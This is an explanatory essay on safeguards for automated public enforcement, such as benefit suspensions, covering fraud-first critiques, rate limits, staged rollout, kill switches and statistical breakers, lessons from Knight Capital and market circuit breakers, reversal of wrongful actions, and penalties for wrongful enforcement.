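Automated systems can also flag cases for investigation instead of acting on them first. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024) describes software at the Securities and Exchange Commission that picks out suspicious filings, and experiments at the Environmental Protection Agency with choosing which facilities to inspect. In both cases a flag leads to an investigation, so the agency gets the speed of the software without imposing a loss on anyone until it has investigated.

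### Gilman's critique of "fraud-first" systems

Gilman, who directs a legal clinic at the University of Baltimore, argues that American benefit systems start from a presumption of fraud. She writes that most of what agencies called fraud before the pandemic was honest error or theft by insiders such as caseworkers. A former caseworker she quotes says that staff could be penalised for approving too much but faced no consequences for wrongly denying benefits. Software built on those priorities tends to flag honest mistakes as fraud. Her leading example is MiDAS, a Michigan system that accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in two years. An audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, and more than a thousand of the accused went bankrupt.

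She doubts that later correction can make up for this. Lawsuits take years, and the accusation may stay on a person's record and affect later job and housing applications. She proposes a "support-first" system in which agencies test their software before using it, publish its error rates, and leave every decision about a possible overpayment to a trained person. They would not use the word "fraud" until a human adjudicator had found intent.

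Defenders of acting first could answer with facts from her own article. Thieves took an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, 11% to 15% of the programme's payments. Only about 1% of identity theft crimes end in a conviction, so a state that pays first and prosecutes later will mostly fail. In Minnesota, officials did not investigate complaints and irregularities, in part because they feared litigation. Defenders would say that strong procedural rights cause this timidity, and that the lost money was meant for poor families.

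Gilman accepts that benefit fraud exists, so this argument does not rebut her. She attributes most of today's serious fraud to organised criminals using stolen identities, and an agency can often stop them by checking identity before the first payment. That takes no income away from existing recipients, but it can make claiming harder. When states used the company ID.me for such checks, it reported that 10% to 15% of users could not pass the automated step, and many then waited more than four hours on average for a video call. Still, identity theft is a poor reason to cut off a genuine recipient whom the agency has paid for years.

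Spending on technology did not reliably stop the criminals either. Gilman cites pandemic contracts worth at least $410 million for the consulting firm Deloitte, whose systems failed to detect or prevent an estimated $22.2 billion in fraud.

### When the argument holds

Acting first is easiest to defend when errors are rare, correction is quick and money can repair the loss. A disputed tax refund can meet all three conditions. If a shop waits ten days for its money, interest usually makes up for the delay. Back payments do much less for a family that has already lost its home. And an agency can't repay people who never appeal unless it looks for its own mistakes.

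## The case for limiting speed: rate limits and staged rollout

When agencies first switch on their software, few know how often it is wrong. Supporters of rate limits and staged rollout would still let an agency act before a case is decided, as long as it starts slowly enough to find its mistakes while they have hurt few people. They accept that some people will wrongly lose money, but they want to keep a single fault from affecting thousands before anyone notices it.

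### How many people a fault reaches

The number of people wrongly hit before a faulty system stops is roughly

wrongful actions = actions per day × share wrong × (days to detect + days to stop).

Suppose the software from the earlier example, which is wrong about 69% of the people it flags, is used in a programme large enough that it doesn't run out of people to flag. Officials need 30 days to realise how often it is wrong and another 5 to halt it. If the agency acts against 1,000 people a day, it will have wrongly acted against about 24,000 by then. At 50 a day, the figure is about 1,200.

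Thirty days is a realistic, perhaps even optimistic, guess for a monthly benefit. Someone whose payment stops may find out only on payday, and then needs time to learn why and to write or call. An official has to review the complaint, and someone has to notice that many complaints have the same cause.

A rate limit gives some protection even against unforeseen faults, because the agency can set the number of actions per day before it starts. It can't set the share of wrong actions or the time it takes to detect a fault, because both depend on a fault that nobody has found yet.

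### When automation acts too widely

Software engineers use rate limits because they have seen automation go badly wrong. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test of the software that shuts down groups of servers. Engineers sent the same shutdown request twice. On the second run, the software received an empty answer about which machines to erase and passed it to a database, which treated the empty answer as all machines. The system then wiped small server installations around the world in less than an hour. Larger installations took over the traffic, so users noticed little, but rebuilding most of the lost capacity took three days.

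*Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a script that Google used to retire old network switches. After the data behind it changed, the script began to treat all the machines that spread incoming traffic across a data centre as retired, and it decommissioned them. The machines kept working only because the change in their status had not reached them.

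In another case, Google had set up a large database to leave the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, a program wiped the machines because it treated the unused disk as a sign that they held no data. A benefits office makes a similar mistake if it treats an unanswered letter as a sign that the recipient is ineligible.

These accidents had different causes, and Perot and Schulman doubt that engineers can make every program safe. They describe a separate service that other software consults before it does anything disruptive. The service can, for example, refuse a request that would retire more than 1% of a data centre's load balancers within an hour. Google has used the service since 2009. Perot and Schulman report that it has prevented many outages, but they give no count.

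An agency could copy this arrangement by having its payment system reject any order to stop a payment unless a separate program has approved it. The cap would then hold even if faulty matching software flagged half the country. But Google could recover from its accidents because it had spare servers and copies of its data. Most families have no spare income, so an agency needs tighter limits than a data centre does.

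### Ways to set a cap

The simplest limit is a fixed number of actions per period. The length of the period matters because a cap of 1,500 a month allows an agency to cut off 1,500 people on the first night, while a cap of 50 a day spreads about the same total over the month.

A token bucket is more flexible because it lets staff catch up after a quiet week but still prevents a mass suspension. The bucket holds a limited number of tokens and refills at a set rate until it is full. Each adverse action uses one token, and when none are left, further actions have to wait. If the bucket holds *B* tokens and *r* new ones arrive each day, the system can take at most *B* + *rt* actions in any *t* days. With a bucket of 100 and 50 new tokens a day, the limit is 1,850 actions in 35 days and 150 in any one day.

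Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, removes ("evicts") programs from a machine that stops responding so that they can run elsewhere. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, it normally limits this to one machine every ten seconds. Huawei Cloud's *What Should I Do If a Pod Fails to Be Evicted?* describes the limit as a token bucket.

Kubernetes also slows down when too many machines seem to have failed. If at least 55% of the machines in one zone look unhealthy, it cuts the eviction rate to a tenth, or stops evictions there altogether in a small cluster. If every machine in every zone looks unhealthy, it evicts nothing, because the most likely explanation is a fault in its own connection to them. The same reasoning applies to benefits. If a data match usually flags 1% of the recipients in a town and one night flags 30%, the agency should first suspect an error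 in its data.

Both Google and Kubernetes also set limits for each location. A national cap of 50 suspensions a day would do little to protect a town if all 50 happened there. Regional caps can also miss a fault that affects a group spread across the country. For example, software that mishandles joint accounts would affect people who share accounts with parents they look after, and an agency could cap suspensions for that group only if it had thought of the group in advance.

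Another option is to limit how many people can be cut off and waiting for a decision at the same time. Google does something like this for machines, for example by letting no more than 5% of a group reboot at once. In a benefits office, each suspension would use a token, which would return to the bucket only when an official had decided the case. With 500 tokens, no more than 500 people could be without both their payment and a decision, even if nobody ever noticed the fault. But the agency must not count a person's failure to reply as a decision, because the cases of people least able to reply would then free up tokens for more suspensions.

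### Matching the pace to the staff

When replies arrive faster than staff can settle them, the backlog grows each day by the difference. Suppose an agency takes 1,000 adverse actions a day, 40% of the people affected reply, and 20 officials settle 10 replies a day each. The agency then receives 400 replies a day and settles 200. After 35 working days, 7,000 people are waiting, and anyone who replies at that point will wait another 35 working days. To keep up, the agency would have to limit itself to 500 actions a day, or fewer in practice, because replies tend to arrive in bursts.

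A backlog can also cause errors. The US tax authority, the IRS, sends automated letters to people when it has no record of their tax return. By late December 2021 it had 6 million unprocessed individual returns, according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS identifies paused taxpayer notices*, so someone could file a return and still get a letter saying it was missing. The head of the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, had urged it to suspend all automated collection notices until it caught up, as she recounts in *An Overloaded IRS Stops Certain Automated Notices*. On February 9, 2022, the IRS (2022) suspended more than a dozen kinds of letter. It later planned to restart collection notices in stages so that staff would not get too many replies at once, as Shaw reports in *Automated Collection Notices to Phase Back In, Taxpayer Advocate Says*.

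A limit on pace did not prevent a much more harmful failure in Medicaid. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept people enrolled, and by February 2023 the programme covered 86.2 million people. States then had to recheck everyone's eligibility. The federal government recommended that they start no more than one-ninth of their renewals in any month, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Releases New Guidance on Unwinding the Medicaid Continuous Coverage Requirement* (2022). One-ninth of total enrolment is about 9.6 million people.

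GAO's *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024) reports that about 420,000 eligible people temporarily lost their coverage because many states checked households as a whole against existing records, when they were supposed to check each person. A child can qualify even when the parents don't. The first removals came in April 2023, and in August federal officials told all states to look for the error. By January 2024, states had restored coverage to everyone they had identified. Most of the compliance problems that officials found in early 2023 were older than the pandemic and had gone undetected while states worked at their normal pace, which suggests that slowing down helps little if nobody is looking for mistakes.

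States will face a similar choice in January 2027, when some Medicaid enrollees move to eligibility checks every six months. According to HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, states can start the new cycle for all of them on January 1 or keep each person's existing renewal date, which spreads out the work. Keeping the existing dates looks safer because a fault would reach fewer people in the first month.

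### Staged rollout

A staged rollout gives the agency a reason to check how automated enforcement is working before expanding it. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the software version, in which engineers release a change to a small part of the system, compare that part with the rest, and then decide whether to continue. An agency could adapt this method.

1. **Silent running.** The software flags people, but the agency takes no action against them. Officials investigate a random sample of the flags. If they check 400 and find that 31% are right, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way.
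2. **A small random sample.** The agency acts on 100 flagged people, chosen at random and not because their cases look clear.
3. **Measurement.** Officials investigate all 100 cases, including those of people who never replied, and compare what happened to these people with what happened to flagged people whom the agency left alone.
4. **Decision.** The agency expands to 1,000 people only if precision is above a threshold that it set in advance. It then measures again before the next step.

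Silent running resembles a technique that Google calls traffic teeing, in which a new version of a program receives a copy of real requests and engineers discard its responses. Silent running can reveal a bad match without anyone losing a payment, but it can't show whether people will understand the letter or get through on the phone. Investigators may also miss errors that don't appear in the records. For example, they would probably have to ask to learn that the savings in a joint account belong to someone's mother.

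Google advises that a test should last at least as long as one unit of work. That is a few seconds for a web page, but for a suspended benefit it is the whole case, including any appeal, so each stage of a rollout could take months. An agency that judges the results after two weeks may count everyone who hasn't replied yet as correctly suspended.

The threshold can come from the cost comparison used earlier for hearings. Rearranged, it shows that acting first is cheaper than holding a hearing first only if

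*p* > (*dH* − *k*) / (*dH* + *w*).

As before, a hearing costs $200 (*k*) and prevents 80% of wrongful suspensions (*d*), and an ineligible person draws $800 while waiting (*w*). If a wrongful suspension does $5,000 of harm (*H*), precision has to be above 79% to justify suspending people before a hearing. If it does $10,000 of harm, the threshold rises to 89%. Software teams tend to start from a convention instead. *Best practices for configuring canary*, part of the documentation for the software release tool Spinnaker, suggests starting with a passing score of 95 and adjusting it by experiment. That is reasonable for a website, but an agency should be able to explain its number to the people it might wrongly cut off.

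Tests can also miss things. Google once sent out a configuration change that made its public services crash repeatedly, almost all at once. An earlier version had passed a thorough test, but the new one contained a rare combination of settings that the test had not covered. Engineers thought the change was low-risk, so it went through a weaker check. The engineer responsible happened to see colleagues complaining and reversed the change within five minutes. An agency should go back to silent running whenever it adds a new source of data or lowers the threshold for a flag, even if the change seems small.

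The navigation company Waze estimates that staged releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). That is worthwhile, but most incidents still require other safeguards. A system that passes a trial can also produce bad results after it is expanded, as the British tax authority found with its Child Benefit checks.

### The cost of leaving fraud alone

A cap protects ineligible people as well as eligible ones. At 31% precision, an agency limited to 50 actions a day instead of 1,000 stops payments to about 10,300 fewer ineligible people over 35 days. If each draws $800 a month, the cap costs about $4.8 million in that period. It also spares about 23,000 eligible people from losing payments, at a cost of about $210 each, which is low if the alternative is losing a month's income.

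At 95% precision, the same cap would cost almost $9,000 for each eligible person it spared, so keeping it that low would be hard to defend. At 50 a day, the agency would also need more than a year and a half to work through the 28,800 flags in the original example. A cap should therefore rise as measured precision improves, which gives an agency that wants to act faster a reason to measure its precision.

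Within the cap, an agency can act first on the cases with the largest suspected losses. It should still choose some cases at random, because it can learn little from the most obvious frauds about how the software treats everyone else.

### When slower harm is harder to notice

A more serious objection is that a slow system produces fewer complaints, so its faults take longer to find. Suppose that 10% of wrongful actions lead to a complaint, and that officials recognise a pattern after 500 complaints. They will then recognise it after 5,000 wrongful actions, whatever the speed. That takes five working days at 1,000 wrongful actions a day, and 100 working days, or nearly five months, at 50 a day. Until then, the cap only spreads the same harm over a longer time. It still helps afterwards, because the system takes fewer wrongful actions while officials work out how to stop it.

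Google's engineers measure a new release separately from the rest of the system, because overall figures can hide its failures. If a release fails 20% of the time but handles only 5% of the traffic, those failures affect just 1% of all traffic, which may look like ordinary noise. An agency should likewise report results for each stage separately, not just for the whole programme.

Random audits are a better answer because they don't depend on anyone complaining. If officials investigate 10 randomly chosen actions a day, then at 31% precision about 7 will be wrong, whether the system takes 50 actions a day or 1,000. If each investigation takes two weeks, the agency will know it has a serious problem about two weeks after launch. If stopping the system takes another 5 days, it will have wrongly acted against about 660 people at 50 actions a day, compared with about 13,000 at 1,000 a day. At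 two hours per case, the audits would occupy about three officials.

Audits are less effective at finding rare faults. A fault that affects 1% of actions would appear in this sample about once every ten days, and officials might attribute it to chance. Complaints still help find such faults, especially if they all come from one town or one kind of household.

### Who can lift the cap?

A cap lasts only as long as the people in charge want it to, and they are often under pressure to show savings. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the raising of welfare debts, greatly increased the number of people it pursued. The United Kingdom went further than most governments by writing a cap into law, but later removed it.

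The cap applied to the move from older benefits to Universal Credit. DWP sends people a notice, and their old benefit ends if they don't claim Universal Credit within a set period, normally three months. DWP doesn't suspect these people of wrongdoing, but the process can stop payments in bulk without a decision on whether each person still qualifies. In January 2019, the minister responsible, Amber Rudd, promised to move only 10,000 people in a pilot and then return to Parliament for permission to continue.

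*The Universal Credit (Managed Migration Pilot and Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2019* required DWP to stop sending notices once it had made 10,000 awards of Universal Credit to people who had received one. Because the limit counted only awards, it left out people who got a notice, failed to claim and lost their old benefit, and a cap meant to protect people should count such losses.

By January 2022, DWP wanted to remove the limit so that the next phase could proceed "without limitation", in the words of its internal paper *Update on UC Regulations* (2022). The Social Security Advisory Committee, an independent body that examines benefit rules, supported testing in small steps in its report, which DWP published with a reply in *The Universal Credit (Transitional Provisions) Amendment Regulations 2022* (2022). DWP had begun with a dozen case managers for 500 people, far more help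 than claimants usually get. But the committee worried that DWP was "setting and marking its own homework", because the criteria for moving to the next phase were not public and the programme's board had no power to pause it.

DWP replied that its existing oversight was sufficient and that the cap no longer suited the way it wanted to test. The regulations abolished the cap from July 25, 2022. Child Poverty Action Group, a campaigning charity, complained that DWP had not published the promised evaluation and seemed to regard reporting to Parliament as an "external barrier".

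By the end of March 2026, DWP had sent notices to about 2.35 million people. Of these, 360,030, or 15%, had not claimed Universal Credit and had lost their old benefits, according to DWP's *Completing the move to Universal Credit*. Some may have known they no longer qualified or may not have wanted to claim, but others may have been ill or never understood the letter, so the figure doesn't show how many of these losses were mistakes. Contacting a random sample of a few hundred would give a fair estimate of how many were still entitled to help.

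One way to make a cap harder to abandon may be to have overrides expire automatically, as they do in Perot and Schulman's system. Google's engineers can override a limit for a good reason, such as fixing a security hole quickly, but each override has a maximum length. A minister facing a wave of fraud could likewise raise a cap for two weeks, after which the old limit would return unless an independent audit supported the higher one. A government with a majority in Parliament could still change the law, but it would have to do so publicly and without a favourable audit to justify the change.

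## The case for a way to stop: kill switches, automatic breakers and reversal

A cap slows a faulty system but doesn't stop it. Software that is wrong about 69% of the people it flags, and that acts on 50 of them a day, still cuts off about 34 eligible people every day until someone halts it. Supporters of kill switches and automatic breakers want to halt such software quickly and restore payments to the people it has already cut off. Restoring payments is much harder. Turning the software off prevents new letters, but a letter that has already ended someone's benefit keeps its legal effect until an official withdraws it.

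### What a stop has to do

Suppose an agency learns that its software mishandles joint accounts like the one held by the woman who lost a benefit because of her mother's savings. The agency has to do five things to stop the harm.

1. Block new actions, so that tonight's match can't suspend anyone else.
2. Hold the actions already on their way. Friday's payment file may leave out several hundred people, and their letters may be waiting at the printer.
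3. Close every other route to the same loss. Caseworkers may be working through last month's list of flags, and a debt collection firm may have a copy. In Australia, a pause on one kind of action did not cover every route.
4. Put people in the right default state, which here means paying everyone whose case is undecided.
5. Reverse what the system has already done, including to people who never complained.

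Turning off the matching software blocks new actions but does nothing else on this list. If the agency has copied Google's arrangement and has a separate program approve each order to stop a payment, the switch is better placed in that program. During a halt, the program would reject every such order, whether from the software or a caseworker, and payments would continue.

### A breaker that counts errors

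An automatic breaker needs a rule for how much evidence of error is enough to halt enforcement. Halting after one mistake would be hasty, but waiting for a sample of 400 cases could take months.

An agency can use a sequential test, a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to reassess the evidence after every case. Suppose the agency can tolerate a system that is wrong in 5% of its actions but not one that is wrong in 20%, and accepts a 5% risk of halting the good system and a 5% risk of clearing the bad one.

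The score starts at zero. An error is four times as likely from the bad system as from the good one, so each error adds the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. A correct case is slightly less likely from the bad system (80% against 95%), so each one subtracts 0.172. The breaker halts the system when the score reaches 2.944, the natural logarithm of 19, because the results are then at least 19 times as likely from the bad system as from the good one. If the score falls to −2.944, the system passes.

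| Reviewed case | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | −0.17 |
| 2 | Error | 1.21 |
| 3 | Correct | 1.04 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.87 |
| 5 | Error | 2.26 |
| 6 | Error | 3.64: halt |

The breaker trips after three errors in a row, or after a third error anywhere in the first ten cases. A system that makes no errors passes after 18 cases. The test takes roughly 20 cases on average to catch a system that is wrong 20% of the time, while a single fixed sample would need about 50 to be as reliable. A system that is wrong 69% of the time would usually trip the breaker after four or five cases. A system with an error rate near 11% is about as likely to pass as to be halted, so the agency has to choose its two rates carefully.

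The agency should reset the score to zero each time the system passes. Otherwise 100 correct cases would leave the score at about −17, and after a bad update it would take 15 errors in a row to trip the breaker. Repeated testing causes some false alarms. At ten reviews per working day, a system with a 5% error rate might halt by mistake about once every 12 weeks.

An automatic breaker needs a steady supply of randomly chosen cases reviewed by someone outside the enforcement team, because the software can't detect its own mistakes. Appeals are a poor substitute for these reviews. Suppose a system is wrong 20% of the time, a tenth of the people it wrongs appeal and win, and the agency counts everyone else as correctly treated. The apparent error rate is then 2%, and the breaker will almost certainly not trip.

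A breaker that measures errors only among appealed cases can halt a system that is within its error limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, and 50 of 1,000 actions are wrong. If half of the 50 people wrongly penalized appeal, along with 2% of the other 950, there will be 44 appeals, 25 of them justified. The breaker would soon halt the system because 57% of the appealed actions were wrong, even though the overall error rate was 5%.

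The reviewed cases also have to be independent. Three errors in a row are weak evidence about a national system if all three people live in the same household. The breaker should also trip if reviews stop arriving. Otherwise, an agency could disable it by moving the reviewers to other work. One way to do this is to allow no more than five adverse actions for each completed review.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

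Financial regulators have long required ways to stop automated trading. The best-known example of why they are needed is Knight Capital, an American broker that sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. It lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

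Knight had installed new code on its eight order-routing servers in stages over several days, but nobody checked each stage, so the staging did not reveal that a technician had missed one server. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones. It was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not retested the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders became 4 million trades.

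Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the fault. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block further orders. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. Trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

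Knight's engineers should have disconnected the router before looking for the cause, and a benefits office should likewise stop a faulty system before investigating it. Even an earlier halt would have left Knight with some unwanted trades. By the time it stopped, it had accumulated about $3.5 billion in shares it had not meant to buy and had bet about $3.15 billion against others, and its loss came from those positions.

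### What trading rules require

The SEC's market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), was already meant to prevent this kind of accident. It requires brokers to have safeguards that reject orders above preset financial limits and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must keep direct and exclusive control of these safeguards and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's own assessment had concluded that it complied. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

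The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. They must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and trader responsible. After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must also plan for the orders and positions that remain after a shutdown, and test their arrangements every year.

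ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, allows a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single kill switch, provided that a single decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them at once.

Exchanges can also halt a whole market. In the United States, unless it is late in the day, trading pauses for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again when the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These automatic breakers respond to falling prices, not to a count of errors.

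### What carries over to public decisions

A benefits agency could adopt much of this. It could record which software version produced each suspension and let one decision halt every route. It could also rehearse a halt each year and check whether the next payment file, the letters and the debt collectors' lists had changed.

Agencies have much worse warning signals than trading firms. A trading firm can count its orders and measure its losses within seconds, and the EU regulation requires alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. An agency can count suspensions just as fast, but it can't tell how many are wrongful until someone investigates.

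A market-wide halt also ends on a timer, because it is meant to give investors a pause. A faulty data match will still be faulty after 15 minutes, so an agency should restart only when it has found the cause and a new random sample has passed the test.

Kill functionality is also narrower than what a benefits agency needs, since it covers only orders that the market has not yet executed. A trader left with unwanted shares can usually sell them at some price, but a family has no similar way to recover from five weeks without income. After halting its software, the agency still has to find the families whose payments it has already stopped.

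### Who may stop, and for how long?

Trading rules mostly leave it to firms to halt their own algorithms. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes that people outside the organisation running the software should also be able to stop it. The proposal covers systems that control power supplies, public buildings and traffic lights. The length of a stop depends on who orders it and why.

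| Who may stop the system | On what evidence | Longest stop |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | Immediate risk to safety or to the system, with full evidence to follow if necessary | 4 hours |
| Designated city official | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service has crossed an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board with community members | The harm is material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

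Any resident could request a stop. One suggested threshold is a disparity ratio of 1.2, meaning a protected group suffers 1.2 times as much harm as everyone else, relative to a baseline such as its demand for power. During a stop, the system could switch only to a fallback that engineers had tested. Traffic lights, for example, would switch to fixed timings with a walk signal in every cycle.

Mushkani tested the idea in simulations. In a power shortage, the disparity ratio fell from 5.61 to 0.69, although the total shortfall stayed the same. At traffic lights, the median wait for pedestrians fell from about 90 seconds to 56, while the average delay for vehicles rose by 6 seconds. These results depend on invented data and on fallbacks built to protect the groups in question. They suggest that a well-designed default state can help, but they don't show that real officials or civic boards would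 use their powers well.

A benefits agency could divide authority in the same way but would need longer periods. If a caseworker halts suspensions because three people with joint accounts have complained, reviewers may need two weeks to find out whether the fault is widespread, so a four-hour stop would be too short. The halt should last until reviewers have checked a random sample of cases, and the agency should have to publish the result by a set date so that it can't prolong a halt without examining whether the halt is justified.

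Someone other than the official in charge of the savings target should also be able to stop the system. The EU trading regulation requires monitoring by a risk function that does not answer to the trader. An agency could similarly let one independent official halt the system, and require that official's agreement before anyone restarts it.

An agency that uses a private supplier's system may not be able to stop it without the supplier's help. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can be stopped, but a legal power to stop a system is of little use if only the supplier has the password. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises that firms should be able to suspend algorithms run by a supplier without the supplier's consent, and government contracts need the same term.

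### Will people use the switch?

Sceptics argue that stops mostly don't work in practice, and an accident at Citigroup's London trading business partly supports them. On May 2, 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The UK financial regulator's *Final Notice* (FCA, 2024) describes a pop-up with 711 warning messages. The trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling, and overrode every warning that could be overridden.

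Automatic controls blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the order, or 94%. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes. A desk covering for absent colleagues had not escalated the alerts it received. Another team emailed that desk about 20 minutes after the cancellation and got no reply.

This is a good argument for having an automatic breaker as well as a kill switch. An official who halts a benefits system may have to explain the lost savings to a minister, but may never be questioned about failing to halt it when they should have. Automatic limits can also weaken. Citigroup had loosened one of its main controls when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and had not since checked whether the new setting was effective.

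### The cost of halting too readily

China's experience is a warning against breakers that are too sensitive. According to MIT Sloan, China set a 5% threshold for its market-wide halt, tighter than the American one, and trading triggered it on two of the first four days. China suspended the scheme in January 2016 (Fortune, *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout*, 2016). *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

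Breakers can also affect behaviour before they trip. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds that prices become much more volatile as a market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The paper calls this the magnet effect.

American trading halts have a better reputation. The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, and the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed trading without causing harm. But the exchanges and trading firms in the group were judging their own arrangements, and nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts. On three of the four days, the market still closed down more than 7%, the fall that triggers a halt. Frequent halts also still occur. South Korea's exchange stopped trading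 for 20 minutes in July 2026 after its main index fell more than 8%, the eighth such halt, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

The magnet effect is a smaller risk for a benefits agency, because recipients can't trip a breaker that uses a random sample. But managers who see the running score approach the threshold might rush through pending suspensions or press reviewers to pass doubtful cases, so the score should be hidden from them.

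False halts cost money in the same way a cap does. If each ineligible person costs $800 a month and 20% of the suspensions would have been wrong, holding them back for a month costs $3,200 for every eligible person protected. If 5% would have been wrong, it costs $15,200.

The agency can weigh the two mistakes differently. If it would rather halt a good system than keep running a bad one, it could accept a 10% risk of a false halt and only a 1% risk of clearing a bad system. The halting score then falls to 2.293, and two errors in a row are enough to halt the system. If the system makes only small cuts to payments, the agency might prefer to risk running a bad system rather than halting a good one.

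### People who depend on the system

Shutting down the software can also hurt the people the shutdown is meant to protect. Software that suspends benefits may also approve new claims and raise payments when someone's rent goes up, so turning all of it off could leave thousands of people waiting for money. The kill switch should block only adverse actions. If the agency can't block those without stopping the rest of the software, the switch isn't usable, so the agency should test this before launch.

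A halt can also cause problems later. If the agency holds 10,000 suspensions and imposes them all on the day it restarts, it defeats its own rate limit, so it should recheck the old flags and apply the usual daily cap. Someone later found ineligible may also owe more because payments continued during the halt. The agency chose to keep paying while it repaired its system, so it has good reason to waive that part of the debt, except in cases of proven fraud.

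If a platform's faulty software is closing innocent people's accounts, halting all enforcement would also leave swindlers free to contact their victims. The platform could instead restore the closed accounts but limit their payments and messages to strangers until a person has reviewed each account. Some innocent users would still be restricted, but much less than if they had lost their accounts.

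### Undoing what the system did

Reversal begins with a list of everyone affected. An agency can compile one quickly only if it recorded the data and software version behind every action. Without those records, it tends to find only the people who complain.

The agency then has to decide whether to restore payments one by one or all at once. In the original example, the software flagged 28,800 people, 69% of them wrongly. At two hours per case, 20 officials would need about 21 months to review them all. It would be better to resume everyone's payments at once and review the cases afterwards, even though about 9,000 ineligible people would also be paid for a while. If 95% of the flags were correct, it would make more sense to review each case before resuming payment, starting with the people who have the least to live on.

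Reversal requires more than restarting the monthly payment. Suppose the woman with the joint account missed two payments of $800, and the agency also recorded a debt of $2,400 for earlier months and took $300 of it from her tax refund. To put her back where she was, the agency has to pay her the missed $1,600, cancel the debt, return the $300 and recall the case from any debt collector. It also has to remove the accusation from her record and tell any other office that relied on it. She shouldn't have to apply for any of this, because requiring an application would again leave out the people least able to respond.

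Even then, she may have paid late fees or borrowed at high interest, and correcting the agency's records will not return that money.

A mass reversal is itself an automated action, and it can go wrong, as Knight's attempted repair did. If the woman has $9,000 in savings, the $1,600 in arrears would put her over the $10,000 limit, and the next match could flag her again. The agency should try the reversal on a hundred people first, confirm with them that the money arrived, and exclude the arrears from the savings test before it pays everyone else.

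## The case for making the enforcer pay for wrongful action

An agency that wrongly suspends a benefit saves money that month. If the person appeals and wins, the agency pays only what it would have owed, and if the person gives up, it keeps the money. The agency doesn't bear the person's late fees, expensive loans or hours on the phone. Supporters of penalties think this is why agencies and firms act too early and neglect safeguards. Checking a random sample of flags, for example, takes staff time but mostly helps people outside the agency.

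*Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in technology companies. A company considering an illegal practice knows that regulators probably won't charge it and that any fine will be modest, so it can treat fines as a cost of doing business.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty gives an enforcer the right incentive if the enforcer expects to pay, on average, for all the harm it does. Most wrongful actions never lead to a penalty, so each one that does has to cost more than the harm it caused:

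penalty = harm ÷ probability that someone finds and penalises the wrongful action.

If a wrongful suspension does $2,000 of harm and has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a penalty, the penalty should be $20,000. In the original example, software wrongly flags 19,800 people, so suspending them all does $39.6 million of harm. If a tenth of them win $2,000 each, the agency pays just under $4 million, but if they win $20,000 each, it pays the full $39.6 million.

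The difference can change an agency's decision. Suppose that suspending an ineligible person before a hearing saves $800, the hearing costs nothing, and the agency considers only its own budget. The agency then gains from acting first if the software's precision is above the level in the last column.

| Penalty per proven mistake | Chance of paying it | Expected cost of a wrongful suspension | Acting first pays if precision is above |
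|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1 in 10 | $200 | 20% |
| $20,000 | 1 in 10 | $2,000 | 71% |
| $20,000 | Certain | $20,000 | 96% |

At $2,000 per proven mistake, the agency would still act first with software that is right only 31% of the time, but at $20,000 it would not. The last row shows that the formula can go wrong if a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected) reaches every victim. A tenfold penalty is then ten times too high, and the agency would hesitate to act first even with software that is right 95% of the time.

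A court therefore needs to know how many mistakes go undetected, which a random audit can estimate. If the audit yields an estimate of 19,800 wrongful suspensions and only 1,980 people have won appeals, the chance that a wrongful suspension is detected is one in ten. An agency that finds and corrects its own mistakes should pay only for the harm they caused, because none of those mistakes escaped detection. The lower payment gives the agency a good reason to look for its mistakes.

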